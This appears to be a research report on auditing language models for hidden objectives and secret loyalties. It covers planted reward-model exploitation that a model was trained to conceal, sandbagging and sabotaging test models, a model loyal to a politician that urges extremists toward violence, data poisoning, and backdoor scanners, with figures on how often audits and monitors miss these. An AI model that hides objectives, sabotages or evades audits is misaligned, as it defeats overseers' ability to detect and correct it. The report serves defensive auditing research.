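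*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested whether this could explain everything. The study put 145 questions on Chinese politics to four Chinese models and five others, repeating each question 100 times. When asked in Chinese, DeepSeek refused about 36 percent of the time, while GPT-4o never refused. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the models from outside China. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist.

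The Chinese models refused less often in English than in Chinese, but this difference was much smaller than the one between Chinese and foreign models. This suggests that Chinese training text was not the whole cause, because if it were, the Chinese models should have behaved much more like foreign ones in English. Pan and Xu also looked at 30 less sensitive topics, such as those the Chinese government allows people to discuss. The Chinese models refused far less often on these, which makes weak technology or different customer tastes an unlikely explanation.

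Since August 2023, Chinese law has required AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and public chatbots to pass a security assessment before release. The regulator also audits how models handle politically sensitive questions. The version of the Chinese model ChatGLM that Pan and Xu tested predates these rules and refused only 10 percent of the time, though its academic origins may also explain the low rate.

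Pan and Xu caution that their comparison does not prove that the rules caused the refusals. Deliberate compliance is still the most likely explanation, because the law requires it and the regulator checks for it. If so, this is a weak example of a secret loyalty, because China has published the rule that the companies are following.

### Political words and insecure code

*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike, looked for steering in work unrelated to politics. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek's R1 model 50 programming tasks and varied who the code was for, such as a bank in Taiwan or an organization run by Uyghurs. It ran each task five times with each of 121 variations, producing 30,250 answers per model. An AI judge graded the code from 1 (very secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). The judge was 91 percent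 accurate at identifying vulnerable code when compared with a human on a sample of 85 answers.

Without any such description, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 percent of the time. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure was 27.2 percent (68 of 250 answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate). CrowdStrike picked this example from 121 variations, so it probably overstates the usual effect. The company also reports that R1's code was significantly less secure when prompts mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China.

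In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek-R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases. It often planned the whole task in its reasoning and then declined in its final answer. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights, so no outside filter could have caused the refusals.

The finding about insecure code is much less certain. In *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*, gersonkroiz describes failing to reproduce it, even with a prompt that described the customer as promoting Falun Gong's ideology. But in that experiment R1 wrote vulnerable code about 85 percent of the time without any trigger, so a trigger could not have raised the rate much. The experimenters also had no background in security, and CrowdStrike had left out many details of its method.

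Even if the effect is real, CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek probably didn't intend it. Training R1 to follow the party line may also have taught it to associate these groups with bad things, and that association may have affected the code it writes.

CrowdStrike acknowledges that political biases were fairly easy to anticipate. DeepSeek's testers could start from lists of what Chinese censors delete, and Grok's users could guess that its owner's name was worth trying. An electricity company checking for a commercial loyalty has a similar advantage, because it already knows who sells transformers. It could give the model two bids, then swap the suppliers' names and ask again. If the model chose Halden both times, it would be choosing based on the supplier's name rather than the bid.

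## A blind audit of a model with a planted objective

Researchers can measure how often an audit succeeds by hiding a known fault in a model and asking people who don't know what the fault is to find it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), calling the exercise an auditing game. Three of four teams found the fault, and only those three could search the model's training data.

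### Planting the objective

The automatic grader in post-training is often a reward model, a second AI system trained to imitate human judgment. Reward models make mistakes that a model in training can learn to exploit. Marks and colleagues set out to build a model that pursues high scores in general, even when this makes its answers worse.

The researchers invented 52 mistakes that a reward model might make. One was giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on AI-written documents that presented these mistakes as real. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the 52.

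The other five served as a test. Haiku had read about them in the documents but had never practiced exploiting them. It exploited them anyway, which a model that had only learned 47 separate habits would not have done. But a model that had learned to act out whatever the documents described would also have exploited them, so the researchers described entirely new mistakes during testing, and Haiku exploited those too. The 52 behaviors have nothing in common except that they supposedly earn high scores, which is why Anthropic is confident that the model had a single underlying objective.

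At first the model readily explained all this when asked. The researchers then trained it never to do so, partly by teaching it that reward models penalize such admissions.

### Four teams and a sample of the data

The people who trained the model kept its objective secret from the four auditing teams. The teams had different levels of access to the model, and three of them also received a representative sample of its training data. The teams began with an open-ended investigation. Then the organizers told them one of the 52 behaviors and asked what caused it and what else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer had to attribute the behavior to errors in reward models and list all 52 behaviors.

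Auditors found the first clues by questioning the model. They noticed odd answers, such as a sushi recipe with chocolate. When they asked the model to rate its personality, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also tried prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it. When the opening looked like private notes about what to leave out, the model sometimes continued by mentioning reward models.

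Another trick uses a language model's ability to write either side of a conversation. The researchers had trained Haiku to keep the secret when it wrote the assistant's replies, but not when it wrote the user's messages. When made to write as the user, it sometimes wrote pointed questions about the assistant's behavior, but this worked in only 1.2 percent of attempts. Asking the model to continue a third-person description of "the assistant" worked in 11.4 percent.

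The decisive step was finding the few training documents that described the reward models' mistakes. A team that found them could read the full list of mistakes, or ask the model for everything it had learned about the subject. On the fastest team, one researcher found the documents in 90 minutes. The team without the training data never worked out the cause.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, also stresses how heavily success relied on the training data. That is plausible given how the winners found the answer, but one losing team is weak evidence because it may have been unlucky or less skilled. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams.

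### Looking inside the model

The fastest team found the documents with a sparse autoencoder. As a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which are hard to interpret because a single number rarely corresponds to one idea. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list from a few entries in a very large dictionary. These entries, called features, are easier to interpret. Researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the texts in which it is most active.

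The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features that became active. One of them was also strongly active on training documents about errors in reward models, which led the team to the planted objective.

The researchers later discovered that semantic search, which ranks documents by how close they are in meaning to a query, found the same documents equally well when given the same sentence. Both the sentence and the documents were about AI systems misbehaving, so connecting them didn't require looking inside the model. This was a simpler explanation than the initial impression that the autoencoder had extracted something the model knew and was hiding.

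The autoencoder did better when the researchers started from a symptom, such as the model writing a recipe for a chocolate omelette. Searching the training data for that recipe finds other recipes, but the features active while the model writes it include some about reward-model errors as well as some about cooking. The researchers switched these features on and off and showed that the features helped cause the model to add the chocolate.

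This is the best evidence in the study that examining a model's internals adds something to searching its data. But the autoencoder had been trained on the planted documents, an advantage that auditors with a ready-made autoencoder would lack. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the test model from Meta's Llama 3.3, which anyone can download, and tried a standard autoencoder on it. One feature was active when the model exploited several different mistakes, for example by recommending films or urging users to vote. The feature was also active on the planted documents, but so it was on chemistry and other technical text. The researchers did not run a blind game, so they don't know whether an auditor would have recognized the feature's importance.

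The two tricks that bypass the assistant's usual role almost never worked on the rebuilt model. This model had the same planted objective as the original and had learned from the same documents, so the difference probably comes from how the researchers trained it to conceal the objective. An auditor who relies on such tricks is therefore depending on gaps in that training.

A newer tool that describes activations in ordinary English may make auditors less dependent on the training data. In *Natural language autoencoders*, Anthropic reports rerunning the game with this tool. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI agents with the tool did better than those without it and could win even without the training data. Its descriptions also include false claims. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing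 (2026) reduced the number of false claims but found that training the tool for longer can make it worse at some auditing tasks.

### AI agents as auditors

Human auditors can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but researchers can start an AI agent afresh as often as they like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* introduced an agent that investigates a model on its own by chatting with the model, searching its training data and examining its features.

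A single run of this agent won the original game 13 percent of the time and tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 percent. Semantic search and interpretability tools were key to winning. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, so the agent may do worse on other models.

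A second agent holds hundreds of conversations at once and looks for anything alarming. It found seven of ten behaviors planted in other test models, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts that a person had to read. Anthropic has used auditing agents in its assessments of the Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 models and in joint work with OpenAI.

One test model can't show whether a tool works in general. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench* by planting each of 14 behaviors in four copies of Llama 3.3. The behaviors include flattery, invented citations and a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. For each behavior, two models learned it from documents that described it, and two from conversations that demonstrated it. Within each pair, one model received weaker training in concealment, and the other received stronger training that also penalized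 confessions.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. In each run, it wrote about 25,000 tokens while investigating, then made ten guesses about the hidden behavior. The run counted as a success if any guess was right. The researchers compared a chat-only agent with agents that also had one of 12 tools, and ran each agent 16 times on each model. The table shows some of the results.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | What it does | Success rate |
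|---|---|---|
| **None** | The agent writes instructions and messages and reads the answers | 35.5% |
| **Text completion, with a helper** | A helper model writes many openings of plain text, and the test model continues them outside the chat format | 58.0% |
| **User sampling, with a helper** | The helper sets up conversations, and the test model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| **Prefilling, with a helper** | The helper writes questions and the first words of the answers | 51.6% |
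| **The same three tools, without a helper** | The agent has to think of the inputs itself | 34.5–35.0% |
| **Petri** | The agent reads summaries and transcripts of 50 automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| **Honesty steering** | The tool shifts the test model's activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Tools that do need it raised the average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2 to 46.9 percent, but they made the agent slightly worse at auditing models with the stronger concealment training. *Pando* (2026), another benchmark, found that when models explain their behavior honestly, questioning them works at least as well as any method that uses their internals. Some of the apparent benefit of interpretability tools may therefore come from information that better questions would also have revealed.

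How the behavior was planted affected the agent's success more than most of the tools did. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded 51.3 percent of the time with models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, but only 22.2 percent of the time with models trained on demonstrations and given the stronger concealment training. With the latter models, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points over ordinary chat.

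A model with the loyalty to Halden would be among the harder models to audit, because the engineer's 400 conversations demonstrate a preference without describing it. Those conversations would also be a much smaller share of the data than in *AuditBench*, where half of the conversations used to plant a behavior demonstrated it. User sampling, which makes the test model write the user's messages, worked well on a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, because it produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. If the Halden model produced users in the same proportions as its post-training data, an auditor would need about 5,000 samples to get one buyer from the engineer's conversations, and would then have to recognize that the buyer mattered.

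One later tool trains the model to describe its own behavior. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, planted known behaviors in hundreds of copies of a model and trained a small add-on that makes each copy report its own. The add-on also works on copies with behaviors that were not in its training. An agent using it succeeded on *AuditBench* 59 percent of the time, and the researchers reported 53 percent for the next-best tool. In the newest *AuditBench* figures, text completion succeeds 58 percent of the time, so the add-on's lead may be tiny.

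Shenoy and colleagues also tested the add-on with the rebuilt version of the original test model. With it, the model reported 16 of the 52 behaviors, compared with two without it, but never named the objective behind them. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, found that the add-on missed some other planted behaviors and consistently reported wrong ones in their place. An auditor who doesn't already know which behaviors were planted could easily believe these false reports.

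### Good tools that don't help

Before giving a tool to an agent, researchers can test the tool on its own by checking whether its output contains evidence of the hidden behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that do well on such tests often fail to improve the agent's results. They call this the tool-to-agent gap.

Part of the problem is that agents underuse their tools. When offered text completion without a helper, the agent didn't try it in two-thirds of runs. When it used prefilling, it often supplied an opening the model would probably have written anyway, which defeats the purpose. The helper raised success rates by generating up to 100 varied inputs at a time.

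Tools can also distract an agent. The Petri transcripts helped the agent detect a model's habit of deferring to mistaken users, raising its successes from 17 to 41 of 64 runs. But its successes at detecting a hidden concern for animal welfare fell from 60 to 37, because it relied on the transcripts and asked fewer questions of its own. Honesty steering produced false confessions from models, which the agent wasted time investigating.

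Even good evidence may not suggest the right explanation. One test model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the tests. The autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming contests, which were close to the answer, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding and puzzles. In another case, the autoencoder's features pointed to AI regulation, and the agent asked about specific policies until it found the model's bias. This raised its success rate from one run in 16 to eight in 16.

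The gap may narrow as agents improve, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025. For now, reporting that auditors had a powerful tool does not show that it helped them find anything. To show that, a developer would have to compare their results with those of auditors without it.

### From the game to a real audit

In the original game, the planted documents described the mistakes the model exploited. Anthropic acknowledges that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with a model. Halden's conversations contain no such explanation. A search for misbehaving AI would miss them, and there may be no revealing feature, because the model was never trained on text saying that it was supposed to favor Halden secretly.

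The auditors also knew that something was wrong with the model, so they could keep looking until they found something. In a real audit, the right answer may be that nothing is wrong. The *AuditBench* agent makes ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones. An auditor who brought a company ten accusations, at most one of them true, would cause a lot of trouble.

Two later games included harmless models to test for false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), auditors at Britain's AI Security Institute and the research group FAR.AI tried to identify which of five models were concealing their abilities. The three harmless models had odd habits meant to mislead the auditors, who wrongly flagged all three and classified only one of the five models correctly. When the auditors were allowed to train the models further, they classified two correctly.

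Anthropic's auditor had an easier task and did much better. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested an audit on two harmless models and three trained to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data. Nobody had trained the saboteurs to evade an audit. A researcher working with an auditing agent classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's report exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had also recorded incriminating conversations with the other two, but these were lost among thousands of transcripts. The researcher found them by reading the transcripts that scored highest for concerning behavior.

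Planted behaviors may also differ from those that arise by accident. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, collected unexpected behaviors that nobody had planted, such as a coding error caused by misleading names in the user's request. They edited the request, ran the model again and measured whether the behavior changed. Then they asked AI agents to predict the results of these edits. Some agents could read only the original conversation, while others could also use a sparse autoencoder or one of two tools that describe activations in words. All three tools had helped in earlier auditing games, but none improved these predictions. The tools usually described details that were already visible in the conversation, without showing which details caused the behavior.

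These behaviors were simpler than most that a safety audit looks for, and auditors often want to know what a model recognized rather than what would change its answer. Karvonen and colleagues therefore don't dismiss the tools, but they think auditors should treat causal claims based on them as only suggestive. Their results apply less directly to secret loyalties, which someone plants on purpose, as researchers do in auditing games.

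Anthropic's researchers still defend the games because auditors of a real model can't tell what they missed. They argue that when the fault is planted, the right answer is known in advance, and that agents can repeat the search often enough to show whether a tool helps. They compare the original game to the contests in which security experts practice breaking into computers. Sheshadri and colleagues report that methods from that game have since informed audits of Anthropic's commercial models.

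This is a good argument for using games to compare tools. But the tools' success rates in games can't be treated as detection rates for real audits, because nobody knows which test models resemble a model with a real hidden objective. Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds of models for this reason. Failures are easier to interpret, because auditors who can't find a planted fault when they know there is one have little basis for declaring a real model free of faults.

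In the original game, Anthropic also gave the auditors data it had not tampered with. If it had removed the planted documents from the sample, the other three teams would have been much closer to the position of the team that failed. Checking that the data is complete is a separate problem, but a future game could at least measure how much tampering hurts an audit by letting the people who plant the objective alter the sample too.

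## A model secretly loyal to one politician, tested by auditors

In Anthropic's auditing game, the winning teams found documents that explained what was wrong with the model. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* reports a test without that advantage. Alfie Lamerton and Fabien Roger built models with a secret loyalty to one politician and tried to find it just by talking to the models. They failed every time unless they already knew the politician's name. An AI system that read a sample of the training data did much better, but Lamerton and Roger tried this only on a very small scale.

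### A loyalty with a narrow condition

The three models have 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights and are based on Qwen 2.5, which anyone can download. Each one encourages a user to commit political violence or sabotage, sometimes with practical steps, if the user has extreme views and seems ready to act on them in a way that would help the politician. It responds normally to everyone else. When a frustrated supporter asked what an ordinary person could do, the model suggested joining an advocacy group.

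What the model does for the politician is decided in advance, but no fixed phrase triggers the loyalty. Lamerton and Roger call the loyalty "narrow" because this puts it somewhere between a backdoor and a model that acts like a human spy.

The loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of 200 conversations that met the condition, regardless of the model's size. It appeared in at most 2.5 percent of 200 conversations about the politician in which the user had no extreme intentions, and in at most 1 percent of 100 conversations with extremists who favored somebody else. Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, classified the conversations. A person checked 50 of these classifications and agreed with 45. The other five were false positives, so the true rates are probably a little lower.

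### What the auditors were allowed to know

Lamerton and Roger audited the models at five levels of knowledge:

| Level | What the auditor knows | What the auditor is looking for |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Models can have hidden objectives | Any hidden objective |
| **2** | Models can also have secret loyalties | The politician, the condition and the behavior |
| **3** | The condition as well | The politician and the behavior |
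| **4** | The politician, but not the condition | The condition and the behavior |
| **5** | Both | Confirmation |

They used five manual techniques. One was asking the model direct questions, and the other four were tricks much like those in Anthropic's game: starting the model's answer, starting a "hidden scratchpad" in which it would supposedly plan its answer, having it continue plain text, and having it write the user's messages. For each technique and level, they wrote ten prompts and collected three answers to each.

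At levels 1 to 3, none of the techniques revealed the loyalty. Each model gave 150 answers per level, so the true success rate could be as high as about 2 percent. Telling the auditor the condition made no difference, perhaps because the model shows the loyalty only when the right politician is also being discussed.

Naming the politician helped a little. These are the success rates at level 4:

| Technique | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
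|---|---|---|---|
| **Asking directly** | 10% | 17% | 10% |
| **Starting the model's answer** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Starting a hidden scratchpad** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Continuing plain text** | 3% | 0% | 13% |
| **Writing the user's messages** | 10% | 0% | 7% |

The best result, 17 percent, comes from five successes in 30 answers. An earlier version of the experiment collected only ten answers per technique, and asking directly never worked. That isn't surprising, because if the true success rate were 17 percent, all ten attempts would fail about one time in six.

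Even at level 5, where the questions could mention both the politician and the condition, the techniques succeeded in only 5 to 17 percent of answers, depending on the model.

Lamerton and Roger could also recognize a real confession because they knew the right answer. Models under this kind of pressure often invent secret loyalties to please the questioner. Across the whole experiment, an AI judge flagged 106 answers as revealing the loyalty, but a person who checked them found that only 71 did. An auditor who didn't know the truth couldn't have separated real confessions from false ones this way.

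In other respects the test was too hard on the auditors. An answer counted only if it matched the politician, the condition and the behavior, so a model that revealed only the politician's name would have scored nothing, although a real auditor would have followed up on the name at once. The prompts were also fixed in advance. In *AuditBench*, writing the start of the model's answer was one of the best techniques when a helper model generated up to 100 varied inputs at a time. The ten handwritten prompts in this test are a weak version of that technique.

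### The automated auditor

Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor that Anthropic released in October 2025. In Petri, one AI model plays the user and makes up situations as the conversation goes on, and another scores the transcripts. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and handed its development to an independent nonprofit in May 2026, according to *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026).

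Petri held 20 conversations with each model at each level. Lamerton and Roger looked at four of its scores, including how concerning the model's behavior was and whether it helped with terrorism. At levels 1 to 4, the loyal models scored about the same as untouched copies of Qwen. A person read the transcripts from levels 1 to 3 and confirmed that the loyalty did not appear in any of them.

At level 5, Petri simulated angry supporters of the politician and provoked the loyalty in 40 to 50 percent of conversations. But the smallest unmodified model gave loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its conversations, more often than its loyal counterpart. Small models are bad at refusing harmful requests, so an auditor who sees one help an extremist learns very little about whether it is loyal to the politician.

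To check that the loyalty was specific to this politician, Lamerton and Roger put four other politicians' names into the level 5 instructions for the 7-billion-weight model. Three of Petri's four scores were higher for the real target. With the manual techniques, the model appeared to confess loyalty to the real target in 18 percent of answers and to each of the others in 4 to 8 percent.

In principle an auditor could repeat this comparison for every plausible person and condition. Suppose the auditor tries 20 conditions for each of the 25 high-priority principals that Banerjee counts, with 20 conversations for each combination. That makes 10,000 conversations, which a well-funded auditor could probably manage. The same search over 2,000 lower-priority principals would take 800,000. Lamerton and Roger think brute force is too expensive for even a moderately broad search, and it fails anyway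 if the auditor doesn't think of the right condition.

Later versions of Petri may do better. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios, along with measures to make the tests harder for models to recognize. Those measures would help more against a model that behaves well because it suspects an audit than against this loyalty, which the auditor misses because the politician never comes up in its tests.

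### An AI monitor reads the training data

The data was much more revealing. Lamerton and Roger prepared three datasets in which 12.5, 6.25 and 3.125 percent of the conversations taught the loyalty, and the rest were ordinary conversations with a chatbot. They drew 100 conversations at random from each dataset and asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to rate how concerning each one was as training data, from 1 to 5, without telling it what to look for.

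| Poisoned share | Poisoned conversations expected in the sample | Conversations rated 5 | Of these, poisoned | Chance that the sample contains any poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **12.5%** | 12.5 | 7 | 5 | Over 99.9% |
| **6.25%** | 6.25 | 5 | 3 | 99.8% |
| **3.125%** | 3.1 | 3 | 1 | 95.8% |

The last column uses the sampling formula from the Halden example. For the most diluted dataset it gives 1 − (1 − 0.03125)¹⁰⁰, or about 96 percent, so the monitor's sample almost always included at least one poisoned example.

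These samples are tiny. With one poisoned conversation out of three, the true proportion among top-rated conversations could be anywhere from about 6 to 79 percent, and one different rating would have changed the count to zero or two. The apparent decline from 5 of 7 to 1 of 3 could be chance, but we should also expect it, because there was less poison to find while the number of false alarms stayed at two ordinary conversations per dataset.

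The monitor probably also missed many poisoned conversations. A sample from the first dataset should contain about 12, but the monitor gave only five the top rating.

Lamerton and Roger think one incriminating conversation should be enough to set off a full investigation. In an earlier account of the experiment, they explain that a reviewer of the most diluted sample would have had to read just three conversations. Two were ordinary conversations with explicit content. In the third, an assistant gave practical guidance for political violence, which they say has no innocent explanation in post-training data.

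This argument is convincing for poison this blatant, but a monitor asked to look for concerning material would have no reason to give Halden's bland purchasing advice a 5.

The three diluted datasets still produced loyal models. In the researchers' own test conversations, the loyalty appeared 56 to 65 percent of the time. When Petri audited these models with full knowledge, it provoked the loyalty in only three of 60 conversations. The audits thus failed partly because the loyalty rarely appears outside conversations like the ones the researchers wrote, which would also make it less useful to the politician. Lamerton and Roger expect a better-funded attacker to overcome this limitation. The resulting loyalty would be more dangerous, but an auditor who played the right kind of user might also find it easier to provoke.

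### Finding 250 documents among millions

A sample of 100 conversations was enough here because at least 3 percent of each dataset was poisoned. In pre-training, an attacker may need to poison far less of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tried to plant a hidden behavior in 72 models, making them write gibberish in response to a certain phrase. 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack failed with 100 documents.

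If the number of documents an attacker needs stays the same while datasets grow, the poisoned share shrinks. The largest models in the experiment trained on 260 billion tokens, and a poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens. If every document were that long, the dataset would contain about 155 million documents, and a random sample of 100 would have about a 1 in 6,200 chance of including a poisoned one.

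To have a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one, an auditor needs a sample of roughly 3 divided by the poisoned share:

| Dataset | Poisoned share | Sample needed |
|---|---|---|
| **Lamerton and Roger's most diluted** | 3.125% | 95 |
| **Halden's: 400 of 2 million conversations** | 0.02% | 15,000 |
| **Souly and colleagues' largest: 250 of about 155 million documents** | 0.00016% | 1.85 million |
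| **250 of the 3.2 billion documents behind OLMo-2-32B** | 0.000008% | 38 million |

The last row is hypothetical, because nobody has shown that 250 documents would be enough for a model of that size.

A company could have an AI monitor read everything instead of a sample, but false alarms would then be the main problem. Haiku gave the top rating to about 2 percent of the ordinary conversations. At that rate, it would flag about 40,000 of the two million conversations in the Halden example and about three million of the 155 million documents. Even a monitor that wrongly flagged only one document in 10,000 would produce more than 15,000 false alarms alongside at most 250 real ones. Lamerton and Roger think better instructions would reduce the false alarms, which is likely, since they asked Haiku only a very general question.

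The comparison with pre-training may also make the auditor's position look worse than it is. Souly and colleagues' poisoned documents end in random gibberish, which an ordinary filter for garbled web pages might well remove. Their backdoor is also much simpler than a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger needed far fewer examples to train a model to respond to a fixed phrase than to make one loyal, so a few hundred documents may be far too few to make a model serve a politician.

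However, an attacker can choose poisoned data that looks harmless. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes poisoning that survived all eleven data-level defenses tested. Questioning the finished models worked better in one case, where an AI judge flagged something odd in every evaluation of a model with a hidden preference for Ronald Reagan, compared with 30 percent for a clean model. The judge did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger, and Petri could hardly distinguish either kind of poisoned model from a clean one.

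### Adding a look inside the model

Draganov and colleagues recommend combining data review, audits of the finished model, and white-box methods. Lamerton and Roger did not try white-box methods, but they encourage others to try them on their models.

One candidate comes from Microsoft, where Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built a scanner for backdoors. It needs the model's files, but no training data and no idea of what the trigger or the hidden behavior might be. It works in four steps:

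1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue, using 510 different settings. Backdoored models tend to reproduce the examples that poisoned them, often including the trigger.
2. It picks out strings that keep recurring in this text.
3. It places each string in front of ordinary questions and looks for signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the question, its answers become less varied, and they differ from what it would normally write.
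4. It tries the ten most suspicious strings and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behavior enough.

The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. It detected 36 of 41 models trained to repeat a fixed sentence and five of six trained to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. The models were fairly small, with at most 14 billion weights.

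In its announcement, Microsoft warns that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and that it is not a "silver bullet". Outsiders can't use the scanner on a model they can reach only through a company's servers. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger, and that they mostly studied fixed triggers.

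A model's loyalty to a politician or an equipment maker may have no fixed trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) tested the scanner on 18 poisoned models without one. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from each contained fragments of the biased content. A person reading that text might have noticed a problem that the scanner had no rule for reporting. Reading the extracted text won't always work, since Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak signs that a model they had backdoored had memorized its poisoned examples.

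Haselhorst and colleagues propose a different comparison. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't trigger the hidden behavior, so the public model doesn't learn it. They then run both models on 5,180 other prompts, sorted into 518 topics, and rank the topics by how much the models differ.

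One of the researchers' test models closely resembles the model loyal to the politician. It gives politically slanted advice only to users who say they work for the federal government and ask for a policy position. On a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking of the relevant topics, the method scored about 0.62 for this model, compared with 0.31 for a random order. This result is a useful lead but far from proof. The researchers also included a few topics close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain them. For Halden, the collection would have to include a prompt about buying transformers.

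In a broader set of tests, no method reliably exposed every backdoor. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models for *ToxScreen* to test what auditors can find when they have the weights and know what kind of behavior they are looking for, but have no training data. Trying some 24,000 short strings one by one recovered the trigger wherever the backdoor worked well. But the researchers had put the real trigger on the list, so this shows that auditors can recognize a trigger when they try it, but not that they would have thought of it. More sophisticated searches never recovered the trigger and instead found general ways around the model's safeguards.

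Triggers defined by meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, are even harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backward from a known bad action to the circumstances that cause it, which worked for toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. An auditor of a secretly loyal model usually wouldn't know which bad action to start from.

Data review and white-box methods still complement each other. An AI monitor can find blatant examples of a loyalty that has no trigger, and Microsoft's scanner can find a trigger in a model whose poisoned data looked harmless or is missing. Both could miss Halden's loyalty, because its data is bland and it has no trigger phrase. But it appears whenever somebody compares suppliers, not just under a narrow condition like the politician's, so swapping the names on two bids would probably expose it.

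Data review also depends on getting the real data. Lamerton and Roger sampled from datasets they had made themselves, so they knew the poison was there. Hughes and colleagues designed their benchmark for cases where the attacker may have deleted the evidence and the auditor has only the model.

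## Proving that a model was trained on the data its developer declares

Unlike Lamerton and Roger, an outside auditor usually has to trust the developer about which dataset was used in training, and a developer could hide problematic data by handing over a clean dataset instead. Researchers have looked for ways to check a declared dataset against the model. Their newest method can usually detect undeclared data in a small model's training, but nobody has shown that it works on models as large as those that leading companies sell.

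### What a proof has to achieve

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023), the Prover is a developer that names the dataset it used to train a model. The Verifier, such as a regulator, runs tests and accepts or rejects the claim. In a valid proof of training data, an honest Prover passes and one that names a false dataset fails, both with high probability. Choi and colleagues assume that the Prover will lie only if it expects not to be caught.

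The simplest test would be to repeat the whole training run and compare the resulting weights. A government that did this for every model would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. The weights also wouldn't match exactly, because the chips introduce tiny rounding differences. A practical test has to use far less computing power than training and tolerate small differences, which leaves some room for cheating.

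Proof of training data grew out of proof of learning, which Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed in 2021 as a way to settle who owns a model. The owner saves copies of the weights during training, and a checker repeats the training between some of them. A thief who has only the finished weights would have to forge the earlier copies. Proof of learning only has to defeat forgers who use less computing power than the original training took, whereas proof of training data has to defeat a Prover who really did train the model and is willing to use more than that on the forgery.

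### The training transcript

In Choi and colleagues' protocol, the Prover gives the Verifier a training transcript. It contains the training data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights saved at regular intervals. Developers already save checkpoints during large training runs. The checkpoints divide the run into segments.

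The most reliable test is to retrain a segment. The Verifier loads the segment's starting checkpoint, trains on the data listed for that segment, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. The segment fails if the difference is too large relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. Retraining a segment takes as much compute as training it the first time, so the Verifier can do this for only a few.

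A cheaper test relies on memorization. A model's loss on a text measures how badly the model predicts it. For a training example *d* and a checkpoint *W*, Choi and colleagues define a memorization score:

M(d, W) = average loss on validation texts − loss on d

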